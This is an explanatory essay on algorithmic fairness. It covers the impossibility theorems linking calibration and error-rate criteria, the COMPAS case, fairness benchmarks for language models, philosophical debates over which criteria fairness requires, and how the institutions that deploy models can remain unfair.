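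Suppose COMPAS had used different cut-offs for the two races, so that in both groups it flagged 62% of the defendants who were arrested again and 34% of those who were not. These figures are roughly midway between the real ones for the two groups. ProPublica's complaint would disappear, but a high-risk label would be right for about 65% of the Black defendants who received it and 54% of the white ones. White defendants could then complain that courts were labelling them on weaker evidence.

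Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than flags. They asked for three things:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group;
- balance for the negative class, which is the same condition for people who don't have the outcome.

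Their theorem says that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Let *y* be the average score of those people and *x* the average score of everyone else. Then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

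Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, they can be the same only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means everyone who has the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. For example, if the base rates are 50% and 20% and *y* = 0.7 in both groups, *x* has to be 0.3 in the first group and 0.075 in the second.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions at once but don't guarantee it. Procaccia and de Raaij describe two groups whose members repay loans half the time on average. In one, people's chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and in the other between 25% and 75%. A bank that lends only to people with at least a 75% chance turns away 56% of those who would have repaid in the first group and practically all of them in the second. The bank applies the same rule to everyone and its estimates are perfect,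 yet its decisions violate equalized odds.

Demographic parity also conflicts with the other criteria. A group's average calibrated score equals its base rate, so calibrated scores can't have equal averages across groups whose base rates differ. Equalized odds doesn't guarantee equal flag rates either. In the table, the first group and the adjusted second group have identical error rates, but the model flags 50% of the first and 32% of the second. When base rates differ, a model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it flags people who have the outcome just as often as people who don't, which makes its flags useless for predicting the outcome.

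The theorems apply however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates each defendant's risk without a computer faces the same choice between criteria. The theorems therefore don't show that human decisions would be fairer. They also don't identify which criterion to give up, and philosophers have argued for both calibration and equal error rates.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people would insist on. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if the data are close to one of the two exceptions. But the gaps between groups can be small even when the data are some distance from both exceptions. Suppose the second group in the table had a base rate of 40% instead of 20%, and the model correctly flagged 320 of its 400 people with the outcome and wrongly flagged 105 of the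 other 600. The true positive rates would be equal, the false positive rates would be 20% and 17.5%, and the PPVs would be 80% and 75%. An agency that tolerates gaps of five percentage points could accept this model on every measure.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied how many more solutions such tolerances allow. They rounded all rates to whole percentage points and counted by computer the combinations of error rates and PPVs that satisfy the formula in two groups at once. The count rose from 3,640 with no gaps allowed to 199,314 with gaps of up to ten points. With a five-point tolerance, many combinations were available when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially if both were near 50%. The count includes combinations that are arithmetically possible but that no one could reach with real data, so it does not show how easy a fair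 model is to build.

Their second test used real records to check whether a list of people, 30% of them wrongly selected, could have false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs that were all close enough across groups. The last column of the table gives the list lengths for which this was possible, as a share of everyone in the data.

| Outcome | Groups compared | Base rates | Lengths of list that worked |
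|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women, men | 21%, 24% | All |
| Employment, New York | Four racial categories | 42% to 50% | All |
| Mathematics exam, Ukraine | Urban, rural | 28%, 40% | 5% to 90% |
| Travel time, New York | Four racial categories | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Men, women | 45%, 90% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, Ukraine | Urban, rural | 9%, 27% | None |
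| Ukrainian exam, Ukraine | Girls, boys | 4%, 11% | None |

The base rates of girls and boys in the last row differ by only six percentage points, but one is 2.5 times the other, and no selection worked. So a small gap in percentage points does not ensure that a selection will work when the outcome is rare, as it usually is in fraud detection.

The program that searched for these lists had access to everyone's true outcome. A real model has only features, which may not distinguish people well enough to find such a list. Bell and colleagues thus refute the claim that the criteria can never nearly agree, but they don't show that ordinary training would find a model for which the criteria nearly agree. In COMPAS, the criteria were further apart even though the base rates differed by only 12 points and were both close to 50%. The false positive rates differed by 21 points, and equalising them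 would have opened a gap of about 12 points in PPV.

The stage at which a criterion applies also matters. Raghavan describes a proposal by Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar in which the score is calibrated and the decisions based on it have equal error rates. Both can hold because calibration is measured on the score, while error rates are measured on what officials do after applying a threshold. The proposal works only if officials follow the threshold mechanically. In other schemes, the model decides a subset of cases in which the groups have equal base rates and passes the rest to a person. The model can then meet every criterion on the cases it decides, but the theorems still apply to the process as a whole.

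Improving one measure need not worsen another, because a more accurate model can improve several at once. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, make this precise for scores that are calibrated across the whole population, though perhaps not within each group. They prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.

Imbalance is a weighted sum of the gaps in average score between members of different groups with the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps in outcomes between members of different groups with the same score. The last factor is one group's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of the people who don't. The model's designers can't change that factor, but they can reduce the error.

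In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, the first group makes up 71% of the people with the outcome and 38% of those without it, a difference of 0.33. A flag can be treated as a score by assigning each person the outcome rate among everyone with the same result. The table below compares the original model with the one whose true and false positive rates are equal across groups.

| | Original model | Equal error rates |
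|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.118 | 0.150 |
| Imbalance | 0.016 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| Total | 0.039 | 0.050 |

Equalising the error rates removed the imbalance but more than doubled the miscalibration. The total rose because the extra false positives made the model less accurate. Elzayn and Goldin saw the same pattern in COMPAS data, where standard fairness methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and raise the total. Giving the models more useful features reduced the total.

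The total is a mathematical limit and a poor measure of how fair a model is. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a total of zero can result from two large gaps. The weights also reflect the numbers of people rather than the seriousness of the harm. A city might reasonably accept a higher total to spare honest people in one group needless investigations.

The theorems also assume that the outcome is yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin show that if the outcome is an amount, an imperfect score can sometimes be calibrated and balanced even when the groups differ. Suppose the outcome is the fraction of a debt that a person repays, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model's only input is whether that fraction is above one half. The model predicts 0.75 for everyone above and 0.25 for everyone below. If one group makes up 90% of the people above and 10% of those below, the groups' average outcomes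 are 0.7 and 0.3. But if the groups don't differ within each half, the score is calibrated for both. It is also balanced, because people who repay the same fraction get the same score. Real data will rarely be this tidy, and the conflict returns under some fairly natural conditions.

The other assumption is that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops it and lets people respond to the system that classifies them. For example, a tax office that changes whom it audits may change who cheats. If these responses make the groups' base rates equal, the conflict disappears. This result is theoretical, and an agency would need evidence that people respond this way before relying on it.

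*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite list of criteria, however long, can certify that a model is fair. Each criterion detects one kind of difference between groups, so a model can meet every criterion on the list while the groups differ in a way that none of them measures. The proof rules out exact fairness in this strict sense but allows approximate fairness, with some loss of predictive power.

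### Why the criteria fit language models badly

Most of these criteria need a decision, an outcome to compare it with and a population in which to count the errors. A language model that drafts letters and answers medical questions has none of these until someone uses it for a particular purpose. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main approaches to fairness and concludes that none can make a general-purpose model fair across all its uses.

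Deleting protected attributes from the training data is unworkable because ordinary writing is full of them. In one example, a woman finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" removes the point of the sentence, which is that she can speak the language in Brazil. Language models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from posts that never state them.

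Applying a criterion such as equalized odds requires choosing a population. A model for predicting reoffending can serve one county, with its own mix of people and base rates. A chatbot serves many places and tasks at once, and the attributes that matter change with the task. A bank should usually ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex. Individual fairness would therefore need a separate measure of similarity for each task.

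A product that combines several models can be unfair even if each model is fair on its own. Suppose an applicant has to pass two screening models, and each satisfies demographic parity by passing half of the applicants in each of two groups. If the models pass the same people in the first group but opposite halves of the second, the combined system violates demographic parity, because it passes half of the first group and nobody in the second.

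Anthis and colleagues' argument, which they acknowledge is not mathematical, is much stronger against certifying a model as fair in general than against testing it in one use. If a city used a language model to flag benefit claims, for example, the flags would have true and false positive rates like any others. The researchers recommend tests for specific contexts and want companies to share data on how people use their systems. They also write that the standard criteria can't be met together in practice "even to an approximation". That claim is too strong, given what Bell and colleagues found for groups with similar base rates.

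Developers have mostly tested language models more simply, by changing the group mentioned in a prompt and checking whether the answer changes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the answer should sometimes change. A synagogue in the United States may restrict its search for a director to Jews, and a shop that bans hats may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Of 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed in 2024, 32 rewarded models for ignoring such differences.

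The paper introduces eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. Four benchmarks test knowledge of facts, such as American discrimination law or which groups are over-represented in an occupation. The other four test value judgments, such as whether it is worse to assume that a Muslim is a terrorist than to assume that an atheist is.

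Each benchmark produces two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of questions in the second 1,000 on which the model wrongly picks a group. A model that gets 600 of the first set right and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the second scores 0.60 on difference awareness and 600/800 = 0.75 on contextual awareness. Guessing scores about 0.33 on both.

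The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored between 0.95 and 1 on popular older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias usually lowered its difference awareness, even on questions of fact. One model correctly said that women were over-represented in an occupation, but when asked to be fair, it said that neither sex was over-represented.

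All ten models are now old, so their scores are little guide to current systems. The benchmarks also rely heavily on American law and Western values, and a reader who rejects the values behind one of the four value-based tests has no reason to want a high score on it. The objection to the older tests doesn't depend on those values, because a model that gives the same answer for every group will get some straightforward legal questions wrong. When Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that encouraged models to differentiate between groups, difference awareness improved, but the models also began to distinguish between groups when they should have treated them alike.

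## Whether fairness requires any of the formal criteria

When base rates differ, no useful model can meet all of the formal criteria. So either some unfairness is unavoidable, or some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden takes the second view. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), he examines eleven criteria and argues that a perfectly fair predictor can violate ten of them.

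Hedden's claim is about predictions, not the decisions people base on them. It concerns unfairness to people because of their group. An interviewer who marks an applicant down for poor eye contact may be unfair, but not in this sense if eye contact is unrelated to the applicant's group.

### Coins in two rooms

Hedden imagines randomly giving each person a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigning each person to room A or room B. A predictor uses the chance on the label as the person's score. It predicts heads if the score is above 0.5 and tails if it is below.

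In room A, twelve people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. Each person tosses their coin once, and for simplicity we assume the results match the labels exactly. In room A, nine of the twelve and one of the eight get heads. In room B, six of the ten with 0.6 coins and four of the ten with 0.4 coins get heads. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, so unequal base rates can't explain what follows.

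| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
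| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row shows a quantity that one criterion requires to be equal in the two rooms, and in every row the rooms differ. The eleventh criterion, calibration within groups, holds because a score of 0.75 goes with heads three-quarters of the time, and the other scores match the frequency of heads in the same way. The error rates differ because room A has mostly clear cases and room B has only close ones.

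The argument has three premises:

1. A condition is necessary for fairness only if every fair predictor meets it.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair.
3. The coin predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria.
4. So none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

The third premise can be checked by arithmetic. Hedden supports the second premise by pointing out that the predictor ignores the rooms and uses only the relevant fact about each person, and that no alternative could be expected to be as accurate.

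### Whether rooms are like social groups

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone accept that the coin predictor does no injustice but deny that this shows much about race or sex. In a handout for their paper, *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (Lazar and Stone, 2023), they say that the gap between the rooms is an innocent statistical artefact, nothing is at stake, and the rooms have no history of injustice. They think the game would start to seem unfair if it were repeated with benefits and burdens attached, and more so against a background of injustice.

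Hedden anticipates part of this reply, saying that payoffs could depend on the predictions without anyone being treated differently because of their room. That seems right for one round. But if the same people stayed in room B for years and lost out from every wrong prediction, they would have a reasonable complaint, though perhaps against whoever ran the game.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label describes that coin alone. A court can't release one defendant a thousand times, the way a researcher can toss a coin, so it has to rely on records of other people. Viganò and colleagues think this conflicts with people's claim to be treated as individuals. Equal error rates might therefore be necessary for fair predictions about people even if they aren't necessary for predictions about coins.

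This correctly limits what the coin case proves, but Hedden has a second version without coins. It uses any calibrated model that predicts reoffending from other people's records, and randomly assigns the people being scored to rooms. Error rates may still differ between rooms, but the model isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. The remaining disagreement is about whether a room is enough like a race for the same conclusion to hold.

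Random sorting rarely produces large gaps. If somebody randomly split Hedden's 40 people into two rooms of 20, the chance that room A would get exactly the twenty clear cases would be about one in 138 billion. His argument needs only one possible case, so this improbability doesn't refute it. But when two large social groups show a gap like this, it almost certainly has a cause other than chance. One possible cause is that the organisation has better information about one group. A lender with long credit histories for white applicants and thin ones for Black applicants would find more clear cases among white applicants, partly because of its own choice of data.

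Lazar and Stone's principle is designed for such cases. A model is just, they say, only if its performance for disadvantaged groups can't be improved without disproportionately reducing its performance for advantaged groups. They mention exam-monitoring software that works worse for people with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the default. The coin predictor passes because nothing could improve its predictions for room B. The lender with thin files fails if it could get better ones at a reasonable cost. The principle sets no threshold for a disproportionate loss, so two auditors could apply it to the same model and disagree.

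Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, challenge the idea that a predictor is fair if it uses only information relevant to the prediction. They describe a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she lacked affordable childcare, and another applicant with the same credit risk but no such disadvantage. An accurate model gives both the same score. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that the two applicants differ in a way that matters, because injustice helps to explain only the mother's score. They want people who use the model's output to take this into account, and doubt that a formula could do it for them. Hedden could reply that the prediction is fair and that the unfairness lies in society or in the loan decision. On his view the bank may still have to act differently, so the dispute here is partly about which part of the system to call unfair.

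### Whether calibration is the exception

Hedden is less confident that fairness requires calibration than that it doesn't require the criteria he rejects. The coin case is consistent with calibration being a requirement but doesn't show that it is one. His reason for thinking it is one is that if calibration fails, the same score is different evidence about members of different groups, which "seems to amount to treating individuals differently" because of their group.

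Hu (2024) replies in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, eight equally large groups all receive a score of 8 out of 10. The table shows the share of each group that has the outcome.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

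The average risk is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But it is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, female and 20. Her score indicates a risk of 80% if we classify her as white, 67.5% if we classify her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three facts. Philosophers call the choice between such figures the reference class problem. Calibration by race shows what Emily's score means only if race is the right way to classify her, and Hu points out that people who appeal to the "same meaning" of scores never argue that it is.

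Calibrating a model for many overlapping groups at once, a technique called multicalibration, narrows the problem but can't remove it, since only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Hu's argument is much more damaging to the claim that calibration guarantees each individual a fair score than to the use of calibration in audits. Hu doesn't claim that calibration is worthless, and an auditor who finds that a score of 8 means a 60% chance of the predicted outcome for one race and 90% for another has learned something important, whatever the right reference class is for any one person.

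Other philosophers deny that fairness requires calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't consider ordinary hiring unfair because it lacks calibration, and that algorithms should be judged the same way. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, equate fairness with non-discrimination and conclude that violating calibration is unfair only in some cases.

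Benjamin Eva proposes a weaker criterion called base rate tracking. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) defines it as the requirement that the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. The idea is that a difference in how groups are treated requires a matching difference in how they behave. The coin predictor meets this criterion too, since the average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room. Stewart, Eva and colleagues prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (2024) that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds except in trivial cases.

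Eva illustrates the difference with an algorithm that scores drivers by credit record alone. The four groups are equally large.

| Drivers | Score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

Among drivers with a score of 5%, the young have a higher risk than the old, and among those with a score of 10%, the young have a lower risk, so calibration by age fails. Young and old drivers have the same average score (7.5%) and the same base rate (3.75%), and Eva judges the algorithm fair to both age groups. Hu disagrees, because credit records predict nothing about young drivers. Young drivers with bad credit get double the score of other young drivers for no reason, and the equal averages across age groups do not help them.

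Base rate tracking checks only averages, so a model could shuffle the scores within each group at random and still pass. The criterion also requires groups with different risks to get different average scores, which people don't always consider fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bags go through the scanner even though some travellers are riskier than others.

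Eva still prefers base rate tracking to individual fairness, which depends on a measure of how similar two people are. If a second algorithm supplies that measure, somebody has to check whether that algorithm is fair, and equally accurate algorithms may measure similarity differently. Comparing base rates avoids these problems, but only because it ignores differences between individuals.

### Why calibration is not enough

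Suppose a lender has applicants' bank statements but scores them by neighbourhood alone. Suppose also that 10% of applicants in the north of the city and 20% in the south default, and that these rates are the same for every race.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| North, default score 10% | 200, of whom 20 default | 800, of whom 80 default |
| South, default score 20% | 800, of whom 160 default | 200, of whom 40 default |

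The scores are perfectly calibrated by race. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 15%, it turns down 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. From the bank statements, the lender would have learned that half of the southern applicants of each race had a 5% chance of defaulting and the other half a 35% chance. It could then have approved 400 more Black applicants and 100 more white ones at low risk. The scores are calibrated whether the lender ignored the statements to save effort or to keep Black customers out.

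Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, because fairness may also limit which information a model uses. He describes a case where calibration conflicts with such a limit. If the coins had no labels, but we knew that every coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30% chance, we could give calibrated scores only by scoring people by their room. Hedden is inclined to do that and give up the rule against using group membership.

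Two systems can have the same error rates and still differ morally. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, compare two ways of sending out police patrols. One uses historical records to predict where crime will happen, and the other responds to crimes caught on cameras spread evenly across the city. Both send more police to minority neighbourhoods. They argue that the first system would still seem less fair even if we adjusted it until both had the same false positive rate.

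They explain that cameras would identify offenders in a just city too, while past crime locations predict future ones largely because segregation and disinvestment concentrated crime in certain places. They call for more caution in punishing people on evidence that would lose its value in a just world. Crime around a busy station would probably cluster in a just city as well, so predictions about the station pass their test. The test is difficult to apply elsewhere because nobody knows exactly what crime would look like without the injustice. But it can identify evidence whose value depends on injustice, which comparing scores with outcomes cannot do.

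### What unequal error rates are evidence of

The neighbourhood lender meets the calibration criterion but has very unequal error rates. It refuses 78% of the Black applicants who would have repaid (640 of 820) and 18% of the white ones (160 of 880). If it used the bank statements and kept the same cut-off, the figures would be 32% and 7%, and the gap would shrink from 60 percentage points to 24. Most of the original gap came from the lender's decision to ignore the bank statements. The rest would remain because more of the Black applicants have a 35% risk.

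In line with this example, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) that equal predictive accuracy concerns what we should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what we do. She therefore looks at how a system balances false positives against false negatives. A court that is more willing to risk jailing harmless people from one group than from another treats the groups unfairly, and a difference between the groups in the ratio of the two error rates may be a sign of this. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

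Hellman regards such a difference as evidence of unfairness, not unfairness itself, because base rates also affect the ratio. Suppose a calibrated model gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.6, and a court detains everyone who scores above 0.5. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 score 0.2 and 500 score 0.6, while in another group, 800 score 0.2 and 200 score 0.6.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
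| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The court uses the same threshold for everybody and so weighs errors the same way for each group, yet the ratios differ by a factor of about seven. A court that cared less about jailing innocent members of the first group could produce a similar gap by lowering the threshold for that group. To tell the two situations apart, an auditor would have to look at the thresholds and what information the court ignored.

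Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King start from a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and that differences between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives are prima facie evidence that somebody does not. As the example above shows, this evidence can't be conclusive, because equal care concerns how people weigh errors, and the ratio also depends on the population.

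Robert Long, another philosopher, opposes equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, but would set a different threshold for each group if a mistake harms one more than another. Suppose that wrongly detaining a defendant is *k* times as bad as wrongly releasing one. As with the benefit claims, the risk threshold for detention is then *k*/(1 + *k*), or 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad. If people in one group are more likely to lose their jobs or homes after a few days in jail, *k* might be 1.5 for them, which would raise their threshold to 0.6. A defendant from that group with a risk of 0.55 would go free, while a defendant with the same risk from a group whose threshold is 0.5 would be detained.

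Setting a separate threshold for each group addresses the harms directly, but it requires well-calibrated scores and an estimate of how harmful jail is for each group. That harm may vary more within groups than between them. A court that could ask each defendant about work and housing would need group thresholds less.

There is also a case for treating equal error rates as more than evidence. Poor people who would repay a loan often lack the features that would show it, since a poor neighbourhood counts against everyone who lives there. The lender therefore wrongly refuses them more often, even if it uses all the available evidence without prejudice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Gray Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". The complaint is serious, and the 24-point gap that remains after the lender reads the bank statements is an instance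 of it. The coin case doesn't answer it, because nobody in room B could have shown that their coin was better than its label. It is still unclear whether equal error rates are the right remedy, because the lender could reach them by refusing more white applicants who would have repaid, which would give Black applicants no better way to show that they would repay.

A flag can lead to help as well as punishment, and all of these views have to account for that. The next table applies ProPublica's COMPAS figures to two uses of the same scores.

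| | Black defendants | White defendants | If a flag means detention | If a flag means job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but flagged | 44.9% | 23.5% | Jailed needlessly | Given help they didn't need |
| New arrest, not flagged | 28.0% | 47.7% | Released, then arrested | Denied help they needed |

Black defendants have the stronger complaint if a flag leads to jail, but if it leads to a place on a good training course, the white defendants who missed out have the stronger complaint. Hedden can say that the prediction is equally fair in both cases and that any unfairness comes from its use. Hellman, Long, and Babic and Johnson King can say that the harm done by each error has changed, so the ratio means something different. Either way, we can't tell from a false positive rate alone whom a model wrongs. The reversal assumes that the course is a benefit. If it came with compulsory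 supervision, or if employers could see who had been flagged, a false positive would again be a burden.

### When enforcing a criterion does harm

Whether or not unequal error rates are unfair, forcing them to be equal has drawbacks. In 2017 Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects using records from Broward County, the source of ProPublica's data. They compared rules that detained the same share of defendants. Jailing everyone above a single risk threshold prevented the most violent crime. Requiring equal false positive rates raised violent crime by released defendants an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained were low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released.

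Sharad Goel, who worked on that study, warned in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. In Broward County, the rule would release more high-risk Black defendants, and if they reoffended near home, many of their victims would be Black. But the rule would also keep some Black defendants who posed no danger out of jail. The estimate therefore reflects a tradeoff between two kinds of harm, and someone who gives enough weight to wrongful detention could accept that tradeoff.

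A group's false positive rate can improve because its members are treated worse. Suppose a court detains 200 of the 500 defendants in a group who would not reoffend, a rate of 40%. The police then arrest another 500 people from that group for trivial offences. The court detains none of them, and none reoffends. The rate falls to 20%, even though nobody is better off and 500 more people have been arrested.

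In other cases, enforcing equality helps no one. Suppose a screening model finds 90 of every 100 cancers in one group and 70 in another, and its developers can't improve the second figure. They could equalise the true positive rates by making the model ignore some of the cancers it now finds in the first group. The model would then miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in that group, and no patient in the second group would benefit. Philosophers call this levelling down. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many fairness methods achieve equality this way, and that researchers seldom report or justify it.

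A few egalitarians think equality has some value even when it benefits nobody, but it would need a lot of value to justify twenty missed cancers. A defender of equal true positive rates can answer that nobody has to enforce them so crudely, and that the 20-point gap is still a good reason to look for better data on the second group. That reply is sound, but it treats the gap as a reason to investigate rather than something to eliminate regardless of the harm. Lazar and Stone's principle avoids the problem because it depends on whether the model could do better for the disadvantaged group, so making the model worse for everyone else doesn't help satisfy it.

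### Closing the gap from an ideal

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton trace these difficulties to a common way of reasoning about justice. They compare the formal criteria with ideal theory, the branch of political philosophy that describes a perfectly just society. Researchers who reason this way ask what equality a just world would have, measure how far the real world departs from it, and change the model to reduce the difference. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that this approach leaves out how the difference arose, who is responsible for it, and what effects changing the model will have.

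Suppose an engineering firm hires 10% of the men who apply and 5% of the women, and we think the rates would be equal in a just world. The firm's managers may be marking women down. Local schools may have steered girls away from physics. Or the firm may treat its female engineers so badly that the best-qualified women apply elsewhere. Demographic parity would require the same change to the hiring model in all three cases. In the first case, it would correct the managers' prejudice. In the second, the firm might do more good by training the people it hires, although it didn't cause the problem. In the third, it would bring more women into a workplace that mistreats them.

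The effects also unfold over time. *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (2022), a later paper by Fazelpour and co-authors, criticises judging models by snapshots of past data without considering the organisations that use them. If the women hired in the third case left within a year, the firm's records would show women as poor hires, and the next model would learn from those records.

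Making the real world match the ideal in one respect can even make things worse. In a just society, a lender might have no reason to record anyone's race. If a lender deleted race from its data today, the injustice would remain, and, as Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach point out, its effect on the lender's decisions would be harder to see.

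## What a fair model leaves unfair in the institution that uses it

A bank or a court can treat people unfairly even if its model meets its chosen formal criterion, because the model makes only part of the decision. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that calling a piece of software fair on its own is a category error. They trace the error to abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs, without its surroundings.

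### Five abstraction errors

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps":

- The framing trap is analysing a model without the people who act on it. A vendor may promise that racial disparities will stay below a certain size if courts use its risk thresholds. But judges follow the recommendations only some of the time, so the promise doesn't cover who actually goes to jail.
- The portability trap is moving a method to a setting it doesn't suit. Software that equalises one kind of error in hiring may do little good in a bail court, where another kind of error causes the most harm.
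- The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. The 80% comparison that US employment regulators use is only a first step. The next questions are whether the employer's test was related to the job and whether a less discriminatory one would have worked as well.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes an institution. Criminal punishment has at least seven purposes, including rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score speaks to only one of them, keeping dangerous people locked up, and may lead judges to give that purpose more weight.
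- The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must involve technology. If defendants miss hearings because they can't afford the journey, paying their bus fares may work better than predicting who will miss one.

Selbst and colleagues still want designers to use mathematics, but ask them to include at least one human or institutional part of the system in their models and to state which parts a claim of fairness covers.

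### Validity, appeals, discretion and purpose

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they might commit, and some critics consider that unjust to every defendant, whether or not error rates are equal across races.

Formal fairness criteria also don't show whether a tool works. A tool that scored people at random would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Some hiring software scores applicants on video interviews or on games such as popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise audits for bias, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its scores predict job performance. When German journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video, one tool gave the applicant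 a much higher score. Employers also use such tools mostly for lower-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres, so poorer people bear most of the indignity of performing for a machine. Comparing applicants within one tool's data can't reveal this, because the tool assessed all of them.

A model's statistics also don't cover appeals against its decisions. The Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, using an algorithm to help pick out suspects. A false positive rate counts each wrong accusation once, whether the family clears its name in a week or spends years in debt. Narayanan thinks agencies resist proper appeals because appeals require staff, and agencies often automated to save on staff.

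Officials' discretion can create a disparity that the model doesn't have. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges in mostly white rural counties released more people in response, while judges in racially mixed urban areas changed less. Within a county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both races. Suppose rural judges release an extra 10% of defendants and urban judges an extra 2%. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants are in rural counties, the release rate rises by 8.4 percentage points for white defendants and 3.6 for Black defendants, even if the tool and every judge treat the races alike. Discretion can also correct a model. Judges often override risk scores for young defendants because they consider them less to blame, and the scores don't measure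 blame.

The last of these omissions is the purpose of the policy. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. They also concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. By the threshold formula given earlier, if wrongly detaining someone is nine times as bad as wrongly releasing someone, courts should detain only people with a risk above 90%. If nobody scores that high, the best policy is to detain nobody on the basis of the score, whether or not the scores are calibrated by race.

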